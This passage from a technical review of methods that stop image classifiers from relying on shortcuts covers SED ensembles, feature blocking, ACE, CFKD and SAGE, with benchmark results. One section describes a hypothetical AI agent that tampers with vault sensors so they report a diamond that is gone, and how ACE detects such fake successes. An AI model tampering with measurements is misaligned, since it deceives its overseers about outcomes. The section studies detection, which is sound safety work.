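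This is a problem for the hearts and squares because the training set has no red hearts to receive a large weight, and a classifier that uses only colour gets every drawing right. As that classifier's loss approaches zero, the weights grow, and the networks are pushed to disagree on green hearts and red squares, which cannot separate colour from shape.

If the training set contains a few red hearts, an ensemble that follows colour gets them wrong, so SED gives them large weights. However, SED also gives large weights to blurred, mislabelled and ambiguous drawings. On pictures outside the training set, Rubinstein and colleagues found that the ensemble members differed most on ambiguous ones, such as a cowboy hat that could also count as a comic book.

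### Reducing the cost for large datasets

Comparing every pair of networks takes much more computation as the ensemble grows, since five networks form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. SED instead picks two networks at random for each batch and applies the disagreement loss only to them. All the members share a frozen vision transformer, pretrained on a larger image collection, and training changes only the last two layers. The members can therefore combine the transformer's features in different ways, but they cannot learn to detect a cue that those features leave out.

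For an ensemble of five, one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took 53 seconds with one random pair per batch and 585 seconds with all pairs. With random pairing, a pass with 50 members took 2,189 seconds, about 41 times as long as with five, which contradicts Rubinstein and colleagues' claim that training time does not depend on the number of members. Random pairing limits the number of comparisons, but computing the weights still requires a prediction from every member.

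### Results on ImageNet

The researchers trained on ImageNet and tested on several collections with the same classes. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them. They used each ensemble in three ways: averaging its members' outputs, averaging their parameters to make a single network, and picking the member with the highest accuracy on the test set (oracle selection). The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-R.

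| Method | Members | Averaged outputs | Averaged parameters | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 44.7% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 5 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary, varied training settings | 5 | 46.5% | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| DivDis loss | 5 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| D-BAT loss | 5 | 45.2% | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| SED | 5 | 48.7% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary, varied training settings | 50 | 48.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
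| SED | 50 | 53.8% | 46.5% | 45.8% |

SED improves the ensemble's averaged outputs. With 50 members, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 42.5% for the best ordinary ensemble to 50.6%, although accuracy on ordinary validation images dropped from 85.5% to 83.6%. The best individual members hardly improved. On ImageNet-R, the best of the 50 SED members was only about one point better than a single network.

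SED's gains on ImageNet therefore arise because its members make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them, not because it has one good member that someone could select. This is useful, but it is not evidence that any member stopped relying on a shortcut.

The comparison is also not quite fair to DivDis and D-BAT. Both used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R as their disagreement set, and a single network classifies 45% of those correctly, so some of the disagreement pushes networks away from correct answers. With ImageNet-A as the disagreement set, the DivDis ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 41.8% to 45.2%. The researchers also trained the D-BAT networks all at once, which Pagliardini and colleagues had found unstable.

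Random pairing, which the researchers introduced to save time, seems to account for much of the improvement. When the disagreement loss covered all five members in every batch, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 44.9%, almost the same as for a single network. With one random pair, it was 48.1% in the same set of experiments. The exact choice of hard images mattered much less. In another test, the researchers trained the members to disagree only on 18,002 images, chosen in advance, on which a pretrained network had low confidence. This ensemble reached 48.5%.

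Rubinstein and colleagues note that random pairing sometimes makes members differ even without a disagreement loss. Training with random pairs and $\lambda = 0$ would show how much of the gain on ImageNet depends on that loss. The gain also depends on the network, since SED and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R when a frozen ResNet-18 replaced the transformer.

### Five different answers to every image

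A strong disagreement loss can make the members differ on images that they should all recognise. On ordinary validation images, the five members of an ordinary ensemble gave an average of 1.05 different answers per image. The five members of one SED ensemble averaged 5.00, so no two ever agreed, and the ensemble's accuracy on those images was 1.0%. This fits the calculation above, in which a large weight makes a wrong answer the better choice for one of the networks.

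The researchers had selected that ensemble to detect corrupted images, such as photographs with added noise. Their score takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adds these up over all classes. With two classes, two members score 1.8 if one gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, but 1.0 if both give it 0.9. The members always gave five different answers, so the ensemble is useless for classifying images. But they were slightly less confident on ordinary images, where the score averaged 3.98, than on lightly corrupted ones, where it averaged 4.16. The score separated the two kinds of image with an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.643 for the best ordinary ensemble.

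A milder setting was more practical. With it, the ensemble gave an average of 1.36 different answers on ordinary images and 4.68 on photographs of plants and animals from unfamiliar classes, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 82.9%. Its AUC for detecting the unfamiliar classes was 0.977, only slightly above the best ordinary ensemble's 0.969.

Unlike the ImageNet tests, a smaller experiment on the original Waterbirds dataset involves a known shortcut. Each ensemble had four members, and DivDis and D-BAT used the validation images as their disagreement set. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

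| Method | Best member | Averaged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT loss | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis loss | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

On Waterbirds, SED's best member was seven points better than the best ordinary one, and SED used no images beyond the training set. Waterbirds suits the method because its training set contains some conflicting images, which are hard for an ensemble that relies on the background. The result therefore supports using SED when the shortcut is usually right in training, but it does not show whether SED helps when the shortcut is always right.

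### Blocking features that earlier networks used

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, also avoids a separate disagreement set, but his first method compares no answers at all. It trains networks one after another and prevents each from reusing the main features of the earlier ones. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which one can write as

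$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the layer responds to it. After training a network, Yunis stores the few patterns with the largest $\sigma_i$, typically three per layer, as the columns of a matrix $V$. The next network starts from random parameters, and its updates become

$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top),$$

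which removes any part of the update that would make the layer respond to a stored pattern. The method removes the same directions from the parameters themselves. If the input were just two numbers, colour and shape, and the first network used only colour, then $v = (1, 0)$ and the second network could respond only to shape.

Yunis tested this on the stacked digits and vehicles from Shah and colleagues, using a small feed-forward network. He swapped either the digits or the vehicles between classes in the test images and kept the labels. For the first network, swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. For networks trained in late rounds, swapping the vehicles produced errors above 70%, so they relied mainly on the vehicles. This is an unusually clear success under complete correlation, because the training data contained no conflicting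 pairs and the method needed no unlabelled images.

Error on ordinary validation images rose over the rounds, and the networks began using the vehicles only after the method had blocked most of the useful patterns in the digits. A user would still have to work out which round produced the intended classifier.

The method helped little at a larger scale. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, then fitted a linear classifier to their features for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. An ordinary ensemble reached 29.8% accuracy and his method 30.4%. Different weights can encode the same information, for example by storing it in another order, so blocking a pattern does not ensure that the next network learns something new. When Yunis compared which images the networks treated as similar, the networks in his ensemble resembled one another about as much as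 those in the ordinary ensemble did. A second method, which penalised this resemblance directly, reached 35.7%.

None of the penalties he tried, including this one, improved on ordinary ensembles of language models. He trained on simple stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia, where an ordinary ensemble had a loss of 7.68. Penalising similar features gave a loss of 7.69, and rewarding different predictions gave losses between 7.66 and 7.69. These differences were about the size of the variation between runs.

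Two of the failed methods gave more weight to difficult examples, meaning words that an earlier model had predicted badly or was unsure about. Their losses were 7.65 to 7.66. Yunis increased the weight of these words in the ordinary training loss and did not train the models to disagree on them, so the results do not test SED. But his explanation is still relevant. He suggests that the hardest examples may already determine the solution that training finds on the whole dataset, in which case emphasising them leads back to the same solution. He also notes that a prediction that differs from the ensemble's may be a correct alternative or a mistake, and that his methods cannot distinguish the two. SED has the same problem because its weight measures only how wrong the ensemble is and does not capture the reason.

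### Disagreement on part of the unlabelled set

In ACE, Daniels and colleagues return to unlabelled images but no longer require the classifiers to disagree on all of them or on a fixed half. The mix rate is the share of these images on which the cues point to different labels. With two classes and one shortcut, it equals one minus the spurious ratio. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, $\bar{r}$. For two classifiers, the method works as follows.

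1. Compute both classifiers' predictions for a batch of $N$ unlabelled images.
2. For each image, multiply their probabilities to get the chance that the first classifier answers "heart" and the second "square", and the chance of the reverse.
3. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, select the $k = N\bar{r}/2$ images where it is most likely.
4. Train the classifiers on the selected images as if the two opposite answers were their correct labels, and ignore the rest of the unlabelled batch.

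Suppose the batch contains one drawing of each kind and the bound is 0.5, so $k = 1$. Both classifiers start out using a mixture of colour and shape, but they differ slightly.

| Drawing | First classifier: "heart" | Second classifier: "heart" | First "square", second "heart" | First "heart", second "square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green heart | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Red square | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
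| Red heart | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Green square | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The program selects the red heart and the green square. It trains the first classifier to call the red heart a square and the green square a heart, so that classifier learns colour. The second classifier receives the opposite labels and learns shape. This turns a small initial difference between the classifiers into two separate rules. Unlike D-BAT's loss, this loss does not reward disagreement on the green heart.

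The selected images have definite labels, so uncertain answers keep the loss high. This fixes a weakness in DivDis, whose loss allows them. Daniels and colleagues argue that confident answers also move each decision boundary into regions with few images, where they expect the boundaries between human concepts to lie.

If the bound is no higher than the true share of each kind of disagreement, the correct pair of classifiers has zero loss. If it is higher, the program has to select images that do not show that kind of disagreement, and even the correct pair has a positive loss. The proof does not show that training will find the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues point out that the correct pair also has zero loss under ordinary training, because it fits all the labels.

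The bound rises gradually from zero, so training begins with the clearest disagreements. A second version is for datasets where one kind of conflict is much more common than the other. It puts all the candidates in one list and selects the most likely disagreements of either kind. Selecting each kind separately works much better on balanced data, while the single list works much better on unbalanced data, so a user needs some idea of the balance between the groups as well as the mix rate.

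### Benchmark results for ACE

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE alongside DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets with different mixes of unlabelled images. They used labelled test data to match classifiers to cues. With a bound of 0.1, ACE recovered the two cues better than the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that.

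The result at 0.1 is probably the most useful in practice, because it corresponds to a spurious ratio of 0.9, which suits neither DivDis nor D-BAT. But ACE replaces their fixed assumptions with a number that the user has to get roughly right.

The original Waterbirds data, in which the correlation is incomplete, show how much that number matters.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
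|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With the better bound, ACE produced one classifier for birds and another for backgrounds, although it trained both on bird labels. DivDis recognised backgrounds much less accurately, so it separated the two cues less cleanly. For recognising birds alone, the two methods are hard to distinguish because the worst-group accuracy of DivDis varied by 8 points between runs. Lee and colleagues had also reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% for DivDis on this dataset without using group labels for tuning, so the two studies' results for DivDis differ by more than the two methods do.

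ACE's settings are easier to choose without target labels than those of DivDis and D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues added the loss on held-out labelled images to the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled images. For ACE, this total was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on the target images, while for DivDis and D-BAT the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. For ACE, a lower loss on the labelled images alone tended to go with worse accuracy on the target images. The company Aligned AI partly funded the study, and a patent on the method is pending.

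### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in overseeing AI systems. Suppose an AI agent guards a diamond in a vault, and sensors report whether the diamond is still there. A language model learns to predict, from a description of the agent's actions, whether all the sensors will report that the diamond is there. If the agent can tamper with the sensors, they may report this even after the diamond has gone. The intended cue is whether the diamond is actually in the vault, and the shortcut is whether the sensors report that it is.

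An existing benchmark provides trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, so the two cues are completely correlated. It also provides untrusted examples, in which an agent may have tampered with the measurements. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE and DivDis on the trusted examples and used the untrusted ones as unlabelled data. They ran two of the benchmark's tasks, the diamond task and one based on generated stories, with language models of 350 million and one billion parameters.

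Most uses of disagreement leave open which classifier to keep, but the structure of this task settles it. An agent in this benchmark never tampers when the outcome is good, so the cues can conflict only when the measurements indicate success and the truth is failure. Daniels and colleagues trained the classifiers to disagree only in that direction. They could then identify the classifier to keep, the one that predicts "failure" when the two differ, without labelling any untrusted examples.

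The experiments measured how well each method distinguished real successes from fake ones, averaged over eight runs. An existing method that looks for evidence of tampering scored best on both tasks, with AUCs of 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on diamonds. On stories, ACE scored below it but well above two simpler baselines, and DivDis scored between ACE and the baselines.

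The winning method learns from untrusted examples in which the sensors contradict one another, a sign that an agent tampered with some and missed others. ACE doesn't use the individual measurements from untrusted examples, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could help against an agent capable enough to leave no failed attempts, though they did not test this. They also used a bound of 0.1, close to the actual rate of fake successes (about 10%), which a user would not normally know.

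The untrusted examples are also harder to judge than the trusted ones, whether or not an agent has tampered, so two classifiers could learn to disagree about difficult descriptions and still fit every trusted label. Daniels and colleagues count such disagreement over unrelated features as one of ACE's two basic limitations. They suggest training the network to represent trusted and untrusted examples more similarly, so that the classifiers have fewer irrelevant differences to use.

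## Retraining one classifier on labelled generated counterfactuals (CFKD and SAGE)

Most disagreement methods produce several classifiers, and someone still has to find out which one uses the intended cue. Another approach is to add generated images to the training set of a single classifier, which requires a label for each image.

Four rules fit the original hearts and squares: colour, shape, "heart and green", and "heart or green". A red heart labelled "heart" rules out colour and "heart and green". A green square labelled "square" then rules out "heart or green", which leaves only shape. Disagreement over an unlabelled red heart would not show which classifier is right.

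DiffDiv's generated images have no labels, so retraining needs another source of labels. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher labels each generated image. In SAGE, the label is the class name in the text prompt that produced the image.

### Editing an image until the classifier changes its answer

CFKD starts from a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. Its developers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested the method on five datasets in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*.

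1. Take a training image and pick a class other than its label.
2. Edit the image until the classifier answers with that class, changing as little as possible.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training set with the original label.
5. Retrain the classifier on the larger set, and repeat the process if necessary.

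Suppose the classifier uses only colour and the image is a green heart. Only a change of colour can change the prediction to "square". If nothing else changes, the counterfactual is a red heart. The teacher still labels it a heart, and it enters the training set with that label.

If the edit also changes the shape, the result is a red square, and the training set already has plenty of those. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) therefore discards edits that change the true class. In the 2025 paper, the text describes adding such images with their new label, but the printed algorithm leaves them out.

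Tiny pixel changes are often enough to change a network's prediction, so CFKD edits images with a diffusion model, which keeps them realistic. Its editing method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), first trains a copy of the classifier that responds more smoothly to small changes. SCE then uses this copy to move the image step by step towards the chosen class, and tries to change only one feature at a time. When SCE edits the same image again, it blocks its earlier changes so that a different cue has to change.

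The diffusion model can itself prevent an edit from changing one feature alone. If it was trained only on green hearts and red squares, the most realistic way to remove the green may be to turn the heart into a red square. Bender and colleagues report this kind of failure in other editing methods, which can turn images from each of the two common groups into images from the other, leaving the mix of groups unchanged.

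### Who decides whether the class has changed

The teacher can be a person who knows the task but has no training in machine learning. Judging thousands of images by hand is slow, so most of the experiments use an oracle, a second network trained on data without the shortcut correlation. CFKD adds an edited image whenever the oracle disagrees with the classifier's new answer. Anyone who had such a network could use it instead of CFKD, so the experiments with an oracle show what CFKD might achieve with a very reliable human teacher.

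A third kind of teacher checks where the image has changed. It needs a mask $M$ that is +1 on the pixels that contain the intended cue and −1 elsewhere. For an original image $x$ and an edited image $\tilde{x}$, the sign of

$$\sum_i |x_i - \tilde{x}_i|\, M_i$$

shows whether most of the change fell on the intended cue. This would not work for the hearts and squares, because a heart's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

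Bender and colleagues compared the teachers on Square, a set of artificial images in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. After one round of CFKD, the human, oracle and mask teachers had all improved the classifier, the oracle most. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance. The improvement therefore depends on correct labels, not just on having more images.

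The teacher also helps decide when to stop. Ordinary validation images usually contain the same shortcut, so CFKD edits them and measures feedback accuracy, the share of edits for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. High feedback accuracy suggests that the classifier now responds to the intended cue. Measuring it requires no group labels, but the teacher has to judge more images.

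### Results on faces, tumours and follicles

Besides Square, the tests used two tasks with CelebA faces. One is to recognise a smile, and the shortcut is the opacity of a copyright tag that the researchers added to each photograph. The other is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The tumour task uses Camelyon17, with the hospital as the shortcut. For these four datasets, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 training images and set the correlation between shortcut and label to 0.96. If the shortcut and the label are both evenly balanced, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images.

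The fifth dataset comes from a real laboratory task, counting follicles in rat ovaries to test whether chemicals are toxic. The classifier has to distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, so the classifier can use size as a shortcut, which gives the correct label for 82% of the 1,507 images.

The table gives average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 50%. DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) retrains only the last layer of a network, using a set with equal numbers from every group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate which direction in a network's internal representation corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding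 to it.

| Method | Square | Blond hair | Smile | Follicles | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 72.7% | 51.3% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Untargeted diffusion images | 54.9% | 72.7% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 74.4% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 74.5% | 68.7% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
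| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 83.9% | 78.7% |

CFKD did best on every dataset except the tumour images. Its lead was large on Square and smiles, but only 1.6 points on blond hair. These figures are averages over groups, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracies. An average of 79.1%, for example, is compatible with 95% accuracy in three groups and 31% in the fourth.

Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other correction methods had perfect group labels. But CFKD had an oracle trained on data without the correlation, which is also valuable information, so the comparison does not show which method would do best for the same amount of human work.

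CFKD also worked on Square and on the smile task when the shortcut was perfectly correlated with the class. DFR cannot run then because two of the groups are empty, and RR-ClArC cannot estimate the shortcut's direction because each class contains only one value of the shortcut. CFKD adds labelled counterfactuals to the empty groups, such as a generated red heart, which fills one of them.

On tumour images, CFKD raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but only from 70.6% to 75.2% for a linear classifier on top of UNI, a large network pretrained on many tissue images. After correction, the ResNet-18 was the more accurate of the two.

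Retraining with CFKD also changed which features the counterfactual edits altered. Before retraining, the edits altered the size of the follicle in the follicle images and the background in the artificial images. Afterward, they altered the inner cells and the small square, respectively. These are selected examples, but they show what the retrained classifiers respond to, which accuracy alone does not show.

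### The choice of editing method

The results depend heavily on how the program edits the images. FastDiME, which Weng, Pegios and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an earlier diffusion method that adds or removes shortcut cues in images. Researchers can use such edits to measure how much a classifier depends on a shortcut. For instance, they could remove the chest drain from the chest X-rays in the DivDis experiments and count how often the classifier's diagnosis changes.

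When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with FastDiME in CFKD, accuracy was still 88.1% on Square but 50.8% on the tumour images, which is lower than without any correction. With DiME, the slower method that FastDiME builds on, accuracy on Square did not improve.

Later papers from the same group report different results for these methods. They measure the gain, the share of the remaining error that a correction removes:

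$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is average group accuracy. An increase from 50% to 75% is a gain of 50. On Square, the 2025 accuracies correspond to gains of 0 for DiME, 76 for FastDiME and 89 for SCE. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, report 0, 9 and 89. A longer study later that year, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, gives averages of 69, 66 and 91 over four runs. Only SCE was stable, so a single paper is weak evidence for ranking the others.

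### Fewer decisions for the teacher

SCE produces about one edit every 50 seconds, so 1,000 edits take about 14 hours. The two 2026 papers replace it with DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), which also lets the teacher judge many edits at once.

DiDAE starts with a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary contains directions $v_k$ in this space, ideally one for each visual feature, such as hair colour or gender. In the later version, an edit moves the image along one direction,

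$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k,$$

where $c_k$ measures how much of feature $k$ the image has and $c'_k$ is the highest or lowest value found in a validation set. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image while keeping details such as pose and layout. The program does not have to search for each edit, so it can produce about 14 edited faces per second.

All edits along one direction are meant to change the same feature, so the teacher can look at a sheet of before-and-after pairs and give one answer for the whole direction. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 edits per direction, judging directions instead of individual edits would reduce the teacher's decisions from 3,000 to 10.

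The next table shows the gain from CFKD with each editing method when an oracle judged every edit. In the tumour data, the hospital and the label were completely correlated.

| Task | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| Blond hair | 23.4 | 35.5 |
| Tumour | 22.2 | 35.0 |

The SCE figures for blond hair and tumours come from single runs, and DiDAE's gain on tumours had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. Even on blond hair, where DiDAE did better, nearly two-thirds of the error remained.

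Judging whole directions did not reduce the gain on Square, which was 80.1, compared with 79.2 when an oracle judged every edit. On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9. The directions for faces separate features less cleanly, so one wrong or doubtful answer affects hundreds of images.

Bender and colleagues write that the method needs no group labels, but their tests on Square and blond hair used similar information. The dictionary for faces came from annotated attributes. The pretrained network for Square had learned to predict each image's actual properties, including background brightness, the shortcut. An unsupervised dictionary did almost as well on Square, but it used the same network. The tumour test supports the claim better because its dictionary came from unlabelled data, although its encoder and diffusion model had learned from other tissue images.

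They also tested a simpler correction, which removes the shortcut's direction from the list of numbers and retrains a linear classifier on the rest. On blond hair, this gained 22.6, compared with 70.6 for CFKD on the same kind of classifier. A pretrained network may store gender in several directions, and this correction removes only one of them, while editing the face changes them all.

DiDAE can also look for shortcuts that nobody has named. It searches a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for those that change a classifier's answer, generates the edited images, and counts the edits that actually change both the answer and the intended feature. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the search found that the classifier treated a view down railway tracks as evidence for a freight car. One round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The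 gain is small, and the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks. Many of the edits rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails.

### A comparison by two of the method's authors

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. The validation images had the same shortcut correlation as the training images, as they often do in practice. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy, which groups images by the parts that influenced the classifier.

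CFKD improved accuracy most consistently. SpRAy did not work well with complex cues or very small groups, so the label-dependent methods are less practical than tests with perfect labels suggest. Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation sets contained so few images from the rare groups.

Both authors also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so this is not independent confirmation. They acknowledge that each edit moves an image towards only one other class, so with ten classes, an image needs nine edits to cover every alternative. All the tests described here have two classes.

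### Generating images for rare clusters

SAGE (Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement) does not use a teacher. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) look for rare kinds of image within each class and generate more of them. They assume that a pretrained network represents images with the same shortcut value similarly, even when nobody has labelled the shortcut.

1. Describe each training image with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and group similar images within each class. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters.
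2. Give each cluster a new word, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "a photo of waterbird" followed by the cluster's word.
3. Merge clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, with rare clusters getting more of them, and train the classifier on the real and generated images together.
5. Generate a smaller set with the same number of images for each merged group, and use it to retrain the last layer, as DFR does with real images.

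If a merged group $G$ contains $|G|$ clusters and $N(G)$ training images, the probability of generating an image for one of its clusters is

$$P = \frac{1}{|G|} \cdot \frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}.$$

Suppose the training set has 90 green hearts, 10 red hearts, 90 red squares and 10 green squares, and the clustering finds these four groups. SAGE then generates 200 images, on average 90 for each rare group and 10 for each common one, so each group ends up with about 100. Merging clusters matters because clustering can split similar images. If the red hearts formed two clusters of five and SAGE did not merge them, 77% of the generated images would be red hearts instead of 45%.

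Clusters may also reflect differences unrelated to the shortcut, such as pose or lighting. To check this, Luo and colleagues measured purity, the share of images that have the most common shortcut value in their cluster. It was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA. High average purity does not guarantee that the clusters separate out the rare groups. On Waterbirds, putting each class into a single cluster would give 86%. On CelebA, about 3,300 images had a different gender from most of their cluster, more than the total of 1,569 blond men, so the same purity would be possible even if no cluster consisted mainly of blond men.

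### How much of SAGE's improvement comes from the new images

Luo and colleagues tested SAGE on the original Waterbirds data, on blond hair in CelebA, and on MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs. In MetaShift's training set, all the cats are on sofas or beds and all the dogs are with benches or bikes, so the surrounding objects perfectly predict the animal. The test photographs show both animals on shelves.

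The table gives worst-group accuracy. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a network relied on most and then trains the network further. DISC looks for visual concepts whose connection with the label is unstable and alters the training data to weaken that connection.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | Blond hair | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
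| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |

SAGE had the highest accuracy of the methods without group labels, though its lead on Waterbirds was only 0.8 points. The figures for the other correction methods come from earlier papers, so the training conditions may differ. DDB, another method that generates images, reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, but it used group information and a separate program to find objects in the images.

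SAGE uses its generated images both for training and for retraining the last layer. The next table separates the two uses. Its fourth row shows the best result from three sizes of the generated set.

| Images used | Waterbirds | Blond hair | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Plus untargeted Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Plus SAGE images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
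| Original set, last layer retrained on SAGE images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Both uses of SAGE images | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and blond hair came from retraining the last layer. This suggests that the ordinary network could already detect the birds and the hair colour but gave the shortcut too much weight. Retraining the last layer would not help a network that had never learned the intended cue. The added training images mattered more on MetaShift.

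On the blond-hair task, retraining the last layer on generated images did much better than retraining it on real, group-balanced images, which gave only 62.8%. But the original DFR paper reported 88.3% with real images. Much of the difference is probably because Luo and colleagues left out two of DFR's usual steps, repeated sampling and a penalty on large weights.

The size of the generated set also mattered. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining alone was 62.6% with two images per cluster word, 68.5% with four and 73.4% with six. With two images, it was lower than with no correction. The threshold for merging clusters also differed between datasets. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they chose either setting, and a user without group labels would have no obvious way to choose them.

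### What the pretrained generator already knows

Stable Diffusion learned from a large collection of captioned images that show animals and objects in many settings. SAGE therefore needs no group labels for its own training set, but it still uses data in which the shortcut and the intended cue vary separately. The classifier also uses outside data, because it starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

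The class name also provides extra information. The labels 1 and 2 would not indicate whether the task concerns colour or shape, but the word "heart" indicates shape to a generator trained on captions of both red and green hearts. A diffusion model trained only on the drawings lacks this information.

Using a pretrained generator was not enough by itself. Untargeted images from Stable Diffusion lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the blond-hair task, and raised it by only 1.4 points on MetaShift. Targeting rare clusters helped, but all of SAGE's targeted images came from the pretrained generator, so the tests do not show whether targeting would work without it. Repeating the experiment with a new generator trained only on the biased images would test this.

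When the correlation is complete, SAGE also has no cluster of red hearts to enlarge. On MetaShift, it could generate more cats on sofas, which were rarer than cats on beds, and the generator might add new surroundings. Luo and colleagues did not test which of these helped. The test photographs all show shelves, so the result measures how well the classifier handles a new background, not what it would do with a cat on a bench.

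Nobody checks the labels of the images that SAGE generates. If the generator draws a landbird when prompted for a waterbird, the image enters the training set with the wrong label, which makes the bird itself a less reliable cue. Gaudi and colleagues found a similar problem when they prompted a diffusion model for blond women and got some people with beards. A CFKD teacher could catch such mistakes, but would have to look at the images.

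The table lists what a user would have to supply for each method, with DiffDiv and DFR for comparison.

| Method | Source of the new labels | Generator and pretrained networks | Information for choosing settings or the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFKD with SCE | Teacher judges each edit | Diffusion model for this kind of image | Teacher's judgements on edited validation images |
| CFKD with DiDAE | Teacher judges each edit or each direction | Pretrained image encoder, matching diffusion model and dictionary | Teacher's judgements on edited validation images |
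| SAGE | Class name in the prompt | Stable Diffusion and CLIP, both trained on images with text | Number of images per cluster and merging threshold, with no stated rule |
| DiffDiv | None | Diffusion model trained on the biased images | Cue-conflict images, with labels for the final choice |
| DFR | Existing labels on real images | None | Group labels on held-out images |
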